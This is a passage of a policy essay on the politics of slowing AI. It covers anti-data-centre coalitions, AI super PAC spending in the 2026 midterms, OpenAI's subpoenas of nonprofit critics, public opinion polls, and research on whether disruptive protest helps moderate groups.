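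The practical reason to build a broad coalition is that it wins. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the "strange bedfellows" that the backlash against AI has brought together, here a socialist senator and a nationalist strategist. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) credits these results to people who were "united in opposition" and wants them to go further. The restrictions could have a large effect, since Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

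If that forecast is roughly right, residents who object to data centres near their homes may do more to slow AI than all the open letters about superintelligence. But this would be a crude way to slow it, because a shortage of data centres takes computing power from hospitals and safety researchers as well as from the training of dangerous models. A company short of capacity may well protect its frontier research and limit how much its customers can use. Builders can also go elsewhere, and Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing".

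Allies of a campaign to slow AI may leave once they have what they want. A town may lose interest when the developer chooses another site for its data center, a publisher when an AI company pays for its books, and a union when it wins guarantees for its members. None of these outcomes makes superintelligence safer. A coalition is therefore more likely to last if it asks for things that each member wants for its own reasons, such as outside audits or liability for harm.

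Campaigners can stay honest about their motives by asking whether they would still support a measure if their allies' complaint disappeared. Someone who fears extinction would still want audits of frontier models if AI companies paid every author for their work, and can say so while campaigning alongside authors. If the same person talks only about copyright because it polls better, the public will eventually notice and reasonably wonder what else campaigners are hiding.

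### Election money

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, put the total at $72.3 million, using a tracker run by Transformer. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cited a total of $79 million across 68 seats from another tracker. By Gage's figures, groups that wanted stronger rules outspent groups that wanted lighter ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

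| Network | Main backers | Aim | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding rules for frontier companies, with support from both parties | Democrats won; most Republicans lost |
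| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates who take it | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) described the contest as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and broadly agreed with him on the subject.

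*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-industry groups "struggled to turn their spending into political wins" in November. Leading the Future and its allies spent as much as $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The groups that opposed industry-friendly candidates claimed eleven wins out of eleven, but they counted one Ohio senator twice.

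Party explains these results better than AI does, so they don't show that voters endorsed restraint. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and nine of the ten people those groups opposed were Republicans. Of the candidates Gage lists as backed by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First the Republican, and the Democrat won. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) says he thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He still expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money, which could matter as much as what the voters intended.

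The spending also hurts the safety side. Anthropic's $40 million is a large sacrifice, but it shows little about the company's sincerity, because self-interested companies also spend fortunes on politics. Sacks can cite it when he says that Anthropic is trying to buy regulation. After the election Brad Carson, who helps run Public First, said, "We showed our might." That may impress politicians, but it will not persuade a voter who suspects that two AI companies are fighting over the rules. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

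Success could also turn restraint into a Democratic cause. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed limits on AI in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She is entitled to make that argument, and a party is easier to hold to a promise it has made. But even with the 56 Senate seats Hashim thought possible, Democrats would need four Republicans to pass an ordinary bill over a filibuster and eleven to ratify a treaty with China. Irwin and colleagues also expect the large and varied new majority to divide over AI.

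### Legal demands on critics

A company can also damage its own standing by how it treats critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena demanded his private messages about the bill. Other nonprofits that had criticised the company, including the Midas Project, reported similar demands.

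Musk was suing OpenAI, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups. Calvin answered that Musk had nothing to do with Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its opponents. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

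If a rival is paying for a campaign, the public has an interest in knowing, and a court can order disclosure of the relevant documents. But messages about a state safety bill had little to do with who was funding the campaign. A small nonprofit also has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide, so such demands can discourage criticism whatever the company intends. Campaigners who publish their donors before anyone asks give opponents less excuse to investigate their funding.

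### What people tell pollsters

Polls in 2025 already found wide support for caution. Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and developing AI as quickly as possible, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned another survey. The best poll of 2026 is by the AP-NORC Center, a research partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) sets out its results. Two other surveys date from the same month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports one for a new group that Bores founded after his defeat.

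| Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 adults | 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly; 9% preferred speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be built |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" |
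| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything |
| Bores's group, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Half said AI is moving too fast |

Two of these polls come from organisations that want a slowdown or stronger rules, but their results are close to those of the others. Gallup's question is especially useful because it mentions a trade-off, and people often support safety in a poll until they hear what they would have to give up. None of the polls asked about the measures that companies and Congress were debating, such as a waiting period or a cap on research compute. Someone who says that AI is moving too fast may want a global halt, or may only want fewer chatbots in the software they use at work.

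Concern about AI is more common among Democrats, but many Republicans share it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The true Republican figure could be about half, because the margin of error for one party is wider than the 2.9 points for the whole sample. Gallup found a smaller difference the year before, with 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans in favour of keeping the rules.

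About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. Campaigners who fear losing control of AI may therefore need to rely on other people's arguments less than they think. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, which is Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

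It is much less clear how strongly people hold these views. Bores's poll asked voters about 13 issues, and AI came last. In NBC's exit poll two months later, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can call many things a major factor, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which affect local bills and land. A politician who reads both polls might reasonably conclude that restraint is popular but few voters would punish a member of Congress for failing to deliver it.

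The public also doubts nearly everyone who offers to take charge. In Bores's poll, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust AI company leaders to decide in society's interest. Politicians do little better. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. This supports Karpf's view that the industry should not set its own pace, but a government that sets the pace will have to earn people's trust while doing so. Independent auditors and published results would help, since voters could then judge a decision without having to trust whoever made it.

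### Whether disruptive protest helps

Campaigners without money or political office sometimes try to get attention by blocking a road or a company's entrance. The best-known experiments on such tactics concern other movements, so they are only a rough guide to AI. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff showed people accounts of protests for several causes, including animal rights and Black Lives Matter. More extreme actions, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement, mainly because observers found the protesters immoral and could not identify with them. The dilemma is that the same actions attract publicity.

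Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found a different effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They told nearly 2,800 people about a moderate group and a radical group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. When the radical group used extreme tactics, people supported the moderate group more, which looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

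A real protest gave a similar but much smaller result. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The study had no comparison group that had missed the protest, so other news may explain part of the change.

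These findings are compatible, because people can dislike the protesters and think better of someone else who wants much the same thing. A blockade of an AI company might make a waiting period sound moderate while damaging the group that organised the blockade. But the moderates gain only if the public can tell the two groups apart, and newspapers tend to group together everyone who worries about AI. After the firebombing of Altman's home, for example, PauseAI had to defend itself because the suspect had used its public chat server. A group that wants to be the reasonable alternative needs to publish and enforce its rules of conduct before anything goes wrong, because few people will believe it if it announces them only afterwards.
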